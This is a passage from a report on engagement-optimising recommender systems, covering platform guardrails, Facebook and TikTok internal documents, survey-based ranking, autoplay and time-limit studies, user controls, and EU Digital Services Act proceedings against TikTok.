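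Other apparent counterexamples in platforms' recent code and statements also lack a cap. X's negative weights lower the scores of unwelcome posts but don't limit how many of them users see. The survey-based models that Facebook and Kuaishou described in 2026 reward predicted satisfaction, so a sufficiently compulsive video could still rank highly despite a low satisfaction score.

The existing methods could enforce a cap if a platform had an estimate of b for each item. YouTube's search needs only a number for each video that it can average over the winners. Suppose that each possible pair of items A, B and C from the previous section is equally common. Ranking by engagement makes B win one pair and C win two, so the winners' average b is about 0.25. The search would subtract w × b from each score and raise w until the average was at most 0.10. With steps of 0.05, it would stop at w = 0.30,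 where B wins two pairs, A wins one and the average is exactly 0.10.

This example also shows a weakness of pairwise tests. At w = 0.30, B has the highest score of the three, so a platform that shows only the top item will show B every time, and the real average will be 0.14. Choosing the top item from hundreds of candidates favours extreme items more than choosing between two. The gap may matter little to YouTube, which mainly wants to keep its experiments comparable with its live ranking, but it would matter a lot to a company that had promised the public an average of 0.10.

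The same software could just as easily protect revenue. An engineer would replace the estimate of b with the advertising income from each view and change the maximum to a minimum. The search would then raise the weight on income until the ranking earned enough, even if that favoured items like C. Spotify's method would work equally well for promoting novel music, variety or tracks that are cheap for the company to stream. The paper withholds the real purpose "for sensitivity reasons" and mentions novelty and diversity as possible uses. It calls the tracks' contributions "bids", a word from advertising auctions, though this may only reflect the auction and budget research that the method borrows from.

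### Who chooses the level?

In all four systems, the important decision about which limit or trade-off to set is made before the algorithm runs. Chang and colleagues treat YouTube's minimum levels as given and don't say who chooses them. Spotify's target is also an input. At Kuaishou, the researchers set the strength of the constraint themselves. Zhou and colleagues are the most explicit about the decision. They want decision makers at Pinterest to see the available trade-offs and pick one that suits current business priorities. Their frontier makes the choice clearer to those decision makers, but users have no say in it.

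YouTube's published algorithm also doesn't specify what to do if no weight on the grid meets a guardrail. A company that imposed both a strict cap on b and a high minimum for revenue could easily run into this problem, and would then have to relax one of the two limits.

In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The journalists Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal documents that MSI gave one point for a like, five for a reaction and 30 for a significant comment. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said in advance that he expected the change to make people spend less time on Facebook, and they did. So a company will sometimes accept a fall in a major engagement metric. But Facebook was also worried that people were commenting and posting less, and the new ranking slowed the decline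 in comments.

Facebook's researchers later found that the change rewarded outrage. One proposed remedy was to remove a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook did this for civic and health content in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed removing the boost more widely. Zuckerberg was willing to test this, on a condition that Stepanov described to colleagues in April 2020: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

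This condition is a guardrail that protects engagement from a measure meant to reduce harm. It gives no number, so whoever decides what counts as "material" can set the limit after seeing the results. About a year and a half later, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had concluded that for such topics the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

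### When reducing harm costs sessions

The clearest case is a Facebook project called "P(Bad for the World)". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes it using an internal summary that *The New York Times* reviewed. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be "bad". Its engineers trained a model to predict these answers and moved the worst posts down people's feeds.

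In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls each visit a session, and its executives closely watch the number of sessions. According to the summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The team then demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable content in people's feeds than the first but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

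The team was trying to reduce harm while keeping the number of sessions above a minimum. Nobody seems to have set a maximum for harm and accepted whatever number of sessions resulted. A company that treats sessions as the constraint will make only the improvements that lose it almost no sessions.

A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, told the newspaper that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over such decisions. This doesn't contradict the summary, since a fall in sessions can be decisive without being the only consideration. Roose and colleagues don't report how large the fall was, which matters because losing 0.1% of sessions to avoid a great deal of harm would be very different from losing 10% to avoid a little.

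The case also isn't direct evidence about b, because a person can want a post on reflection and still think it bad for the world, or click impulsively on a cat video that does the world no damage. But the project shows that a large platform could survey users about a harm, predict it for every post and use the predictions in ranking. The second version also shows that a milder demotion can bring some benefit without a measurable loss.

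Temporary changes met less resistance. Roose and colleagues report that after the 2020 US election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's quality scores for news publishers, which made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent. An internal Facebook plan, the *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, proposed a month-long test of three ways to slow or limit resharing in countries at risk of violence, and reserved these measures for crises. A company can more easily accept lower engagement for a few weeks than build it into every later growth forecast.

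TikTok faces similar allegations in court. The State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) alleges that the company strictly limits any change, including safety changes, that could reduce the time people spend on the app. According to a law firm's summary, Hunton's *Massachusetts AG Unveils Internal TikTok Documents in Lawsuit Alleging Child Addiction Strategies*, Massachusetts alleges that TikTok rejected a non-personalised feed that might have reduced compulsive use, because of the likely effect on business.

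Researchers can build the same priority into how they judge a method. Using a public short-video dataset, Cai and colleagues compared several systems with a baseline that imitated the existing recommendations. Relative to that baseline, one alternative cut "hate" responses by 57% but also cut watch time by 7.4%, while their own method cut "hate" responses by 19% and raised watch time by 2.2%. They ruled out the alternative because they had defined the problem as one in which watch time came first. A company that put reducing "hate" responses first might have chosen it.

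### What can outsiders check?

The four papers describe their methods well but give outsiders little way to check what the methods achieve. They mostly report percentage changes from undisclosed levels. Outsiders can't tell whether a 2.25% fall in "a video property" at YouTube is serious, or whether Spotify listeners should welcome more streams of the designated tracks.

Public explanations of ranking have a similar limitation. Meta describes the steps Facebook uses to order posts and the types of predictions and signals that usually matter most. This helps users understand why a post appeared, but not whether the company keeps harm below some level. Even the exact weights, which X has published, aren't enough to determine that, because the average of b, or of any other quantity, also depends on which posts are available and what the models predict for millions of real users.

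A limit can also fail without anyone outside noticing. Fortune (2022) discusses an internal Facebook report about a fault that let posts the company had meant to demote into the News Feed and raised their views by as much as 30%. Osborne said the fault had no meaningful long-term effect because few posts were eligible for demotion, but gave no data to support this. The published rules could have been right throughout, because the fault was in how the system applied them.

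To check a cap on b, an auditor would need the limit, the company's definition of b, and a random sample of what users saw. YouTube's random pairs would help test how a proposed weight affects the ranking, but they can understate the average, so the sample would have to come from ordinary feeds. The auditor could then estimate b without relying on the company's model, perhaps by asking some of the same users the next day whether they were glad they had watched each item.

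## Which design changes help users, and what do they cost in engagement?

Few platforms ask people the next day whether they were glad they watched something, so the evidence on what helps users comes from company trials, leaked documents, an audit of Twitter and some laboratory work. A change that removes only the bias-driven component of engagement, b, immediately lowers engagement by that amount. The platform may recover the loss later if people who regret less of their time are also less likely to leave, so the length of a trial matters nearly as much as the change it tests.

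### What people say about the tweets an algorithm picks

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement ranking with what Twitter users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Each participant then saw both sets of tweets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

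Comparing against the chronological list accounts for whom people choose to follow, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The survey answers add information about what people want to see, since a person might follow those accounts and still not want their angriest posts. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

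| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship, political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

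A difference of 0.47 means, roughly, that a random tweet from the algorithm would seem angrier than a random chronological one 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A difference of 0.06 corresponds to about 52%. So overall, the algorithm gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted than chronological order did, but it did worse on politics.

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten they most wanted to see. People were bound to prefer this list, because their own answers had produced it. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less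 hostile tweets, hostility fell a good deal and readers did not see more from their own side. Ranking by stated preference can therefore serve individual users and still cause social harms that the preference component doesn't include.

Nobody used the third timeline as a feed, so the audit couldn't measure how much it would reduce engagement. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and each answered at a single point in time. Over several years, the algorithm also influences whom people follow, which changes what appears in their chronological feed.

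### What a chronological feed costs

Companies have directly measured how much chronological feeds reduce engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public evidence with the experience of 18 workshop participants, including staff from seven large platforms. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users mostly chronological feeds. Over the next three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A group of Twitter users kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users.

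People with Twitter's algorithm saw about 61% more tweets a day than people without it. In the audit, users wanted the average tweet chosen by the algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations more than the average tweet they would have seen without it. The figures come from different people and years, but they suggest that the extra use was a very poor measure of how much better the tweets were. A user may well still enjoy seeing 61% more tweets of much the same quality.

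A chronological feed also buries posts that people would have been glad to see, so part of the lost time belongs to the preference component, and the loss isn't a measure of b either. The feed also lacks some of the protections that platforms add to their usual ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that the chronological feeds of 2020 increased the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The same experiments found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. Chronological feeds are therefore the clearest case of a change that greatly reduces engagement with no clear benefit to users, although some people may still prefer a feed whose rule they understand.

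### Quality scores and the length of a trial

Platforms have had better results from adding quality scores to engagement ranking. A quality score depends on the item rather than the viewer, and might estimate how likely a post is to be clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues found that posts with higher engagement often have lower quality. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

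Several changes looked different after a few weeks than they did later:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowers the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality scores for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
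| YouTube adds watch time to clicks as a target in 2012 | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| Facebook tests a mostly chronological feed in 2018 | Time spent down 3% after ten days | Still falling when the test ended |

Platforms typically decide after one or two weeks whether to launch a change. On that schedule, YouTube would have rejected the demotion of tabloid videos, and Facebook would have concluded that it was better off without its quality scores. In Ghanem and colleagues' simulated film service, too, the policies that were reducing customers' trust looked best at first. A company can partly correct for this by keeping a small group of users on the old ranking for a year, as several platforms do.

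These cases probably make quality scores look more profitable than they are on average. Most come from company executives or leaked files, and a company has more reason to talk about a sacrifice that worked than about one that didn't. The chronological feed also shows that an early loss in engagement can grow. Even when use later rises, retention figures don't show whether people come back more often because the feed wastes less of their time or because they have formed a habit.

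Surveys about individual items offer a more direct signal. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them in ranking. One said its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Even weak predictions can improve a ranking when a platform applies them to billions of items. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another Facebook analysis, adding a prediction of whether the user would dislike a post raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

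The best evidence that a design change can help users without reducing engagement comes from the 2026 trials at Meta and Kuaishou, where survey-based ranking raised both favourable survey answers and engagement. It is less certain whether the gains last. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, but others didn't, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether such models improve retention.

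### Why overall satisfaction hardly moves

People's opinion of a whole platform is much harder to change than their opinion of individual posts. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 was one of the largest ranking changes any platform has made. It raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5% compared with users who kept the old ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. When Instagram hid like counts on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, and well-being didn't change.

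Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ranking usually changes broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Only large platforms can run a trial of the larger size, and everyone counted in it would have to answer a survey.

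Ranking can still be harmful when such a trial finds no effect. An average change of 1% could be a 10% change for a tenth of users, possibly those with the least self-control. Diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. So YouTube researchers have worked on reducing unhealthy content for the 5% of users who see the most of it, instead of lowering the average. Trials that randomize individual users also miss changes in what creators make, because both groups choose from the same pool of posts.

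Participants from one platform summed up their experience as "a narrow scope works". They could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but found it very hard to raise general well-being. A company that wants to know whether it has reduced b would therefore learn more by asking users about regretted viewing than about happiness.

### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

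A recommender can also learn from an intervention and undo it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week from late April 2022, the platform added a small bonus to the ranking scores of clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. The bonus applied to a random tenth of users between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

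The researchers compared 100,000 users from the promoted group with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the promoted group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Total use remained 0.8–1.0% higher for the next six weeks, after which the difference was no longer clear. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Live broadcast viewing, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, didn't change.

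Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it collected little data that could correct the error. The campaign made it show them more of these videos, people responded, and the recommender changed what it showed them. Afterwards, the promoted group's feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sport, which tend to appeal to the same people as celebrity videos, and a smaller share of books and current affairs.

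The explanation is plausible, but the effect is surprisingly large. Only 18.5% of the promoted group received a sleep clip, compared with 2.3% of the other group. If the campaign worked only through those clips, seeing one raised late-night use by about 93%. A clip of under 30 seconds could hardly do that by itself, so nearly all of the effect would have to come from later recommendations. But the measured changes in the feed were small. The share of games grew the most, from 3.92% of recommended videos to roughly 4.07%, a relative increase of about 4%. People also became more likely to play the videos they were offered in almost every category, which could reflect better choices within categories or a change in the users themselves.

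Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between users and content, and it was, as measured by clicks and viewing time, but they didn't measure sleep or regret. More viewing at three in the morning after a message about going to bed looks more like b than a. The recommender had no data to distinguish the two, because it received only new responses from people who kept watching. A platform that ran a similar campaign could keep those responses out of its training data, and would need to follow users for weeks after the campaign ended.

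### What breaks, autoplay and longer menus should do

Some changes alter the interface but not the ranking. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) distinguishes features that keep a session going without interruption, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, from push notifications, which bring people back.

Kleinberg and colleagues fit several of these features into their model of two selves, in which p is the chance that an item triggers the impulsive self. Autoplay raises p because the next video starts before the reflective self can step in. A suggested break works like a dull item in the feed, slightly lowering the average value of the session but giving the reflective self a chance to leave. It may stop people who were watching only on impulse, while those who still want to watch will carry on.

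Suppose that switching off autoplay cuts p by a fifth and changes nothing else. With the values used earlier (v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9), the results depend heavily on the content:

| | Session with autoplay | Session without | Utility with autoplay | Utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very moreish content (p = 0.8) | 14 items | 11.8 items | 1 | 3.2 |
| Hardly moreish content (p = 0.1) | 10.11 items | 10.09 items | 4.89 | 4.91 |

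On the very moreish feed, engagement falls by 16% and the user's utility more than triples. On the other feed, neither changes much. Since W is 1, each item the platform loses is worth exactly one unit to the user. So if the model is right, a company that rejects every interface change that noticeably lowers engagement will reject the ones that help users most. The exception is a feed so moreish that people have begun to quit, where the same change could bring them back.

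The model also suggests using breaks as a test. If many people leave right after one, they had probably been staying on impulse. Likewise, if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues apply similar reasoning to videos embedded in other apps, which people start watching without having decided to visit the platform. Notifications seem likely to have a similar effect, though the model doesn't cover them.

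The number of recommendations shown at once matters as well. A longer menu is more likely to include something good, but each thumbnail is another chance to trigger an impulse. Suppose each option has a 50% chance of being excellent and a separate 20% chance of triggering the impulsive self:

| Options shown | At least one is excellent | Impulse makes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 49% |
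| 5 | 97% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 89% |

Going from three options to ten improves the best option only slightly and takes most of the remaining decisions away from the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the menu that maximizes engagement tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user, but not always, because a longer menu can also make the reflective self more demanding and quicker to leave.

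### Time limits and self-control

There is less public trial evidence on interface changes than on ranking changes. *ADDICT* (Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Vienna Chamber of Labour, links infinite scroll, autoplay and urgent notifications to compulsive use. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show how much use would fall without those features. *Addictive online design* (2026), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reviews how well policy measures work, along with gaps in the evidence and points of debate.

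In the best-known estimate of the overall problem, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. They inferred this figure by fitting an economic model to how people in an experiment responded to optional limits on their own phone use and to temporary payments for using their phones less. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that part of social media use is habit.

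The 31% is probably the closest thing to a measurement of b's share of engagement, but it covers everything that leads people to use social media more than they would like, including habit and having a phone at hand. A perfectly accurate ranking would remove only part of it. The limits cut use by 16%, about half of the estimated problem. Later work on habit, such as the simulations by Livella and colleagues, has been more theoretical than experimental.

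Platforms' own limits seem to work less well. Since March 2023, TikTok has required users under 18 to actively extend their time if they want to continue after 60 minutes in a day. The campaign group People vs Big Tech objects that young people can easily dismiss the prompt, and that TikTok's ban on notifications after 9 p.m. for users aged 13 to 15 leaves them exposed to notifications for most of the day. According to the European Business Review, a draft European Parliament report concluded that time limits had not reduced use and that they made individuals responsible for a design problem.

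These findings don't necessarily contradict the experiment. Its participants chose their limits in advance and found them hard to override, whereas a teenager who reaches a default limit mid-session has to decide when impulse is strongest, and can dismiss the limit with a tap. The European Commission reached a similar view in February 2026, when it said that TikTok's existing protections fell short (TechCentral.ie, *European Commission finds TikTok contravened Digital Services Act*, 2026). It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (EP Think Tank, 2026).

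### Controls that few people touch

A platform can also let users adjust the ranking themselves, but Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms no more than a few percent do so, apart from choosing whom to follow. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of its algorithmic feed. Prompts and more visible buttons can increase participation, and one platform raised it as much as tenfold.

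Low use of a control doesn't show that users are happy with the default. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two versions of a control for hiding like counts. When users had to switch it on, 0.72% did. When it was on from the start, 35% left it on. Changing the default had more effect than offering the control, so neither figure can be taken as the share of users who prefer to hide like counts.

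Controls that few people use will reduce a platform's engagement only slightly and do little for most users, but they can still provide useful data. Cunningham and colleagues found that negative feedback, such as hiding a post, often agrees well with quality scores and surveys, so complaints from a small minority can improve the ranking for others. Platforms have to guard against people who report posts only because they disagree with them.

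Newer controls are meant to take less effort. On 13 October 2026, Facebook began letting users write instructions, which a language model interprets and which can change recommendations within the same session. Trattner points out that this makes detailed requests easier, since a user can ask for fewer disaster videos without losing the local paper and doesn't have to hunt for the right setting. Instagram has topic controls for its main feed, Reels and Explore. TikTok offers keyword filters and topic sliders, but says the sliders don't remove a subject entirely.

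Trattner is mainly concerned about instructions that conflict with a user's later behaviour. If Facebook treats "no more disaster videos" as one signal among many, a few late-night clicks could gradually bring the videos back. Resetting the whole feed doesn't solve this, because the recommender immediately starts learning from behaviour again. He proposes that a request to pause a topic should hold for a stated time whatever the user clicks on, and that auditors should test whether excluded topics return early. Such a rule would let users decide once, on reflection, as the successful phone limits did.

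There is some evidence that people can describe a better feed when asked. The 20 young adults who designed news feeds for Kim and colleagues rated those feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one built to maximise engagement. But they were judging their own work, and the researchers had left out people whose clicks already matched their stated preferences. The researchers also didn't test whether anyone would keep reading such a feed.

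### What it costs to train a feed by behaviour

People who don't use the controls can still try to influence the algorithm by refusing to watch some items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how much patience this takes. In the model, users decide whether to start an item by reflection, but impulse determines how long they stay. The algorithm is designed to maximize viewing time and learns from what users accept.

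Suppose a tempting clip holds the user for ten minutes once started, and a documentary they value more holds them for four. An algorithm that maximizes watch time will recommend the documentary only if the user accepts fewer than 40% of clips, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. The user therefore has to turn down more than 60% of clips, including many they would have mildly enjoyed. This is harder if many other users really do prefer the clips, because the algorithm will at first predict that this user does too.

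Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the user looks. Shirali proves that users who look beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm towards what they want, while those who don't end up serving the algorithm's goal. As a simplified example, suppose a clip is worth 1 to the user and a documentary 2, and the user must refuse ten clips in a row before the algorithm switches to documentaries for good. The user loses 1 on each of the first ten recommendations and gains 1 on each one after that. If later recommendations count for a little less than earlier ones, refusing the clips is worthwhile only for someone who looks at least about 15 recommendations ahead.

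If the user can watch the clip but also press a "not for me" button, which takes 0.1 in effort, ten presses are much less of a burden than ten refusals, and the user needs to look only about five recommendations ahead. Shirali's formal result similarly shows that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead the user must look. Pressing the button needs to take some effort, because people would otherwise press it carelessly and the algorithm would learn little from it.

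The result depends on an algorithm that interprets each signal perfectly and responds optimally for its objective. Real recommenders may learn more slowly or give the button very little weight. A platform also has a reason not to offer the button, because in this example each user who succeeds watches four-minute documentaries instead of ten-minute clips. The model leaves out competitors and users who leave over the long term, which could make the lost watch time worthwhile for the platform.

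However, steering can also increase engagement. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) study groups of users who deliberately interact with niche content so that the recommender will show it to others. Of 100 people they surveyed, 32 said they had watched, liked or avoided something to influence other people's feeds. In their model, this kind of steering can reveal a minority's tastes that the recommender would otherwise miss. Everyone's recommendations are then at least as good as before, and engagement rises.

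Part of that last result follows from the definition of engagement, which counts every extra like by the organisers as a benefit to the platform. The researchers also ran a simulation on data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. Recommendations improved for the targeted niche readers, with little effect on overall accuracy. But the simulation assumed that 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books took part, a share few real campaigns could expect. Like the policy of showing niche items in the model by Besbes and colleagues, this approach corrects poor learning, not exploitation.

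### Would people pick the better algorithm?

Users could choose between several algorithms instead of training one. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested whether people recognise which algorithm serves them better. The 284 participants, recruited online in the United States, picked lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how much each participant would value them, based on an earlier measurement of the participant's attitude to risk. The other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for the "platform" to provide.

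Participants made ten choices with each algorithm. They knew that there were two, labelled by number and colour, but not what either was designed to do. The lotteries they chose were worth about $6 on average with the better algorithm and about $0.70 less with the platform's. After adjusting for their attitudes to risk, the loss was about $0.57 per choice. They noticed a difference, since they took the top item 21% of the time with the platform's algorithm and 45% with the better one. They spent about 18 seconds per choice with either algorithm.

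Schleef then gave each participant a dollar to spend on the chance of getting one algorithm or the other for ten more rounds. An even chance was free, and each extra percentage point cost two cents. On average, people spent $0.14 in favour of the better algorithm, which bought seven percentage points, worth about five cents in better lotteries. At that price, paying made no financial sense whatever a person's attitude to risk, so the small average payment doesn't show that people failed to see the benefit.

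The amount people paid was almost unrelated to how much they personally stood to gain. The gain, any time saved and the order of the algorithms together explained about 3% of the differences in payment. Some people paid to get the worse algorithm. Schleef concludes that offering a choice may not be enough to protect consumers, although some might pay for a better service.

A real feed would make the choice harder in some ways, because people can't tell a video's value from its thumbnail, whereas the lotteries showed their exact odds. But people would have months to compare two feeds, while these participants had about six minutes, and a platform could tell them what each algorithm optimises. The experiment also didn't involve temptation, since the worse algorithm offered poorer lotteries without making them harder to resist. With a tempting feed, people might know which algorithm was better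 for them and still use the other one.

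## What do laws and courts require?

Because a choice of feeds may not be enough to protect people, several governments have begun to regulate the feeds themselves. Few of their laws specify what a company's ranking should aim for. Most regulate things officials can observe more easily, such as the data used in the ranking, the controls on the screen or the reports the company files. A company can often change these and still reward the bias-driven component, b.

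### Duties to explain and to assess risks

The European Union's main law on platforms is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, explain why some matter more than others, and describe any options users have for changing them. A platform that truthfully says it ranks videos by predicted viewing time meets this duty, even if much of that viewing is impulsive.

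Articles 34 and 35 go further, but only for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and platforms must consider how their recommenders contribute to them. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can mean changing the recommender.

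These articles apply the welfare standard described earlier, which is based on harm to users. Regulators can therefore act against harmful content even when users sincerely want it. But a feed that takes up an hour of everyone's evening without damaging anyone's health may fall outside the articles, even if people regret the hour.

The European Commission enforces these duties and has tested them most fully on TikTok, which has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). In its preliminary findings of 6 February, the Commission argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender reward people with a constant supply of new content and put their brains on "autopilot", which is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by the impulsive self (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*,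 2026). It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

Such indicators are crude, but a regulator can obtain them without solving the identification problem. The Chinese sleep campaign looked like an improvement when judged by clicks and viewing time, but use between 1 and 5 a.m. would have indicated a problem. The number of app opens is less informative because some people open the app to reply to friends.

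The Commission thought TikTok needed to change its basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender. The company rejected this view, as Daher (2026) reports in *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*.

### The case about rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission added preliminary findings about how TikTok ranks videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, and analysed about 20,000 with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and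 experts in system design. Officials said they knew of no other regulator that had taken similar action against engagement-based recommendation.

TikTok already has tools that should break up such sequences. It uses "dispersion" techniques to vary the feed, lets people refresh it, and provides a "not interested" button. The Commission found that dispersion didn't reduce repetition enough, that refreshing helped only briefly, and that the button stopped working after a while. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator, make the controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly.

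This is probably the closest any regulator has come to demanding an accurate objective. A user who presses "not interested" has made a considered choice, and the Commission objects to letting a few seconds of later behaviour override it. But its stated concern is mental health, so a ranking that met the demand would not necessarily reflect what users want in other respects.

Dropping viewing time also wouldn't stop the remaining signals from reflecting impulse. A cliffhanger clip that gets more likes than a documentary, as well as more viewing, will still rank above it. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by a German digital-rights centre, points out that people also like or share videos because they think a subject deserves attention, not because they want to see more of it.

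TikTok disputes the findings, saying the Commission made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresent the platform's architecture (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*). The company says it has a strong safety record and gives users direct control over what they see. It can now inspect the evidence and respond in writing.

The Commission opened these proceedings in February 2024 and by November 2026 had made only preliminary findings on addictive design and rabbit holes. If it confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie puts the maximum at about €10 billion. This assumes a turnover of nearly €170 billion for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which doesn't publish the figure. The centre also notes that the Commission could order interim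 measures before a final decision, and that the Commission made preliminary findings about addictive design at Instagram and Facebook in July 2026.

### What TikTok's own assessment leaves out

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's published risk assessment for 2025. In the assessment, TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly watching permitted videos can harm people. But it includes this risk in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", along with dangerous challenges and contact with other users, and rates only the category as a whole. The rating is medium-high before TikTok's safeguards and medium after them.

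The evidence for the lower rating includes the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola argues, this number can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove. TikTok also doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates, and it measures its user controls by how many people adopt them rather than by how those people's feeds change.

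TikTok seems to have had better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had used about 10% of users as a control group and withheld from them changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

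A comparison with that group could show how much the changes reduced repetition, which removal figures can't. Regulators want proof that a safeguard works, but the usual way to get it is troubling because it leaves some people without the safeguard. A company could limit such a trial to adults who agree to take part, or stop it as soon as the benefit is clear, but either choice would reveal less about the teenagers who concern regulators most.

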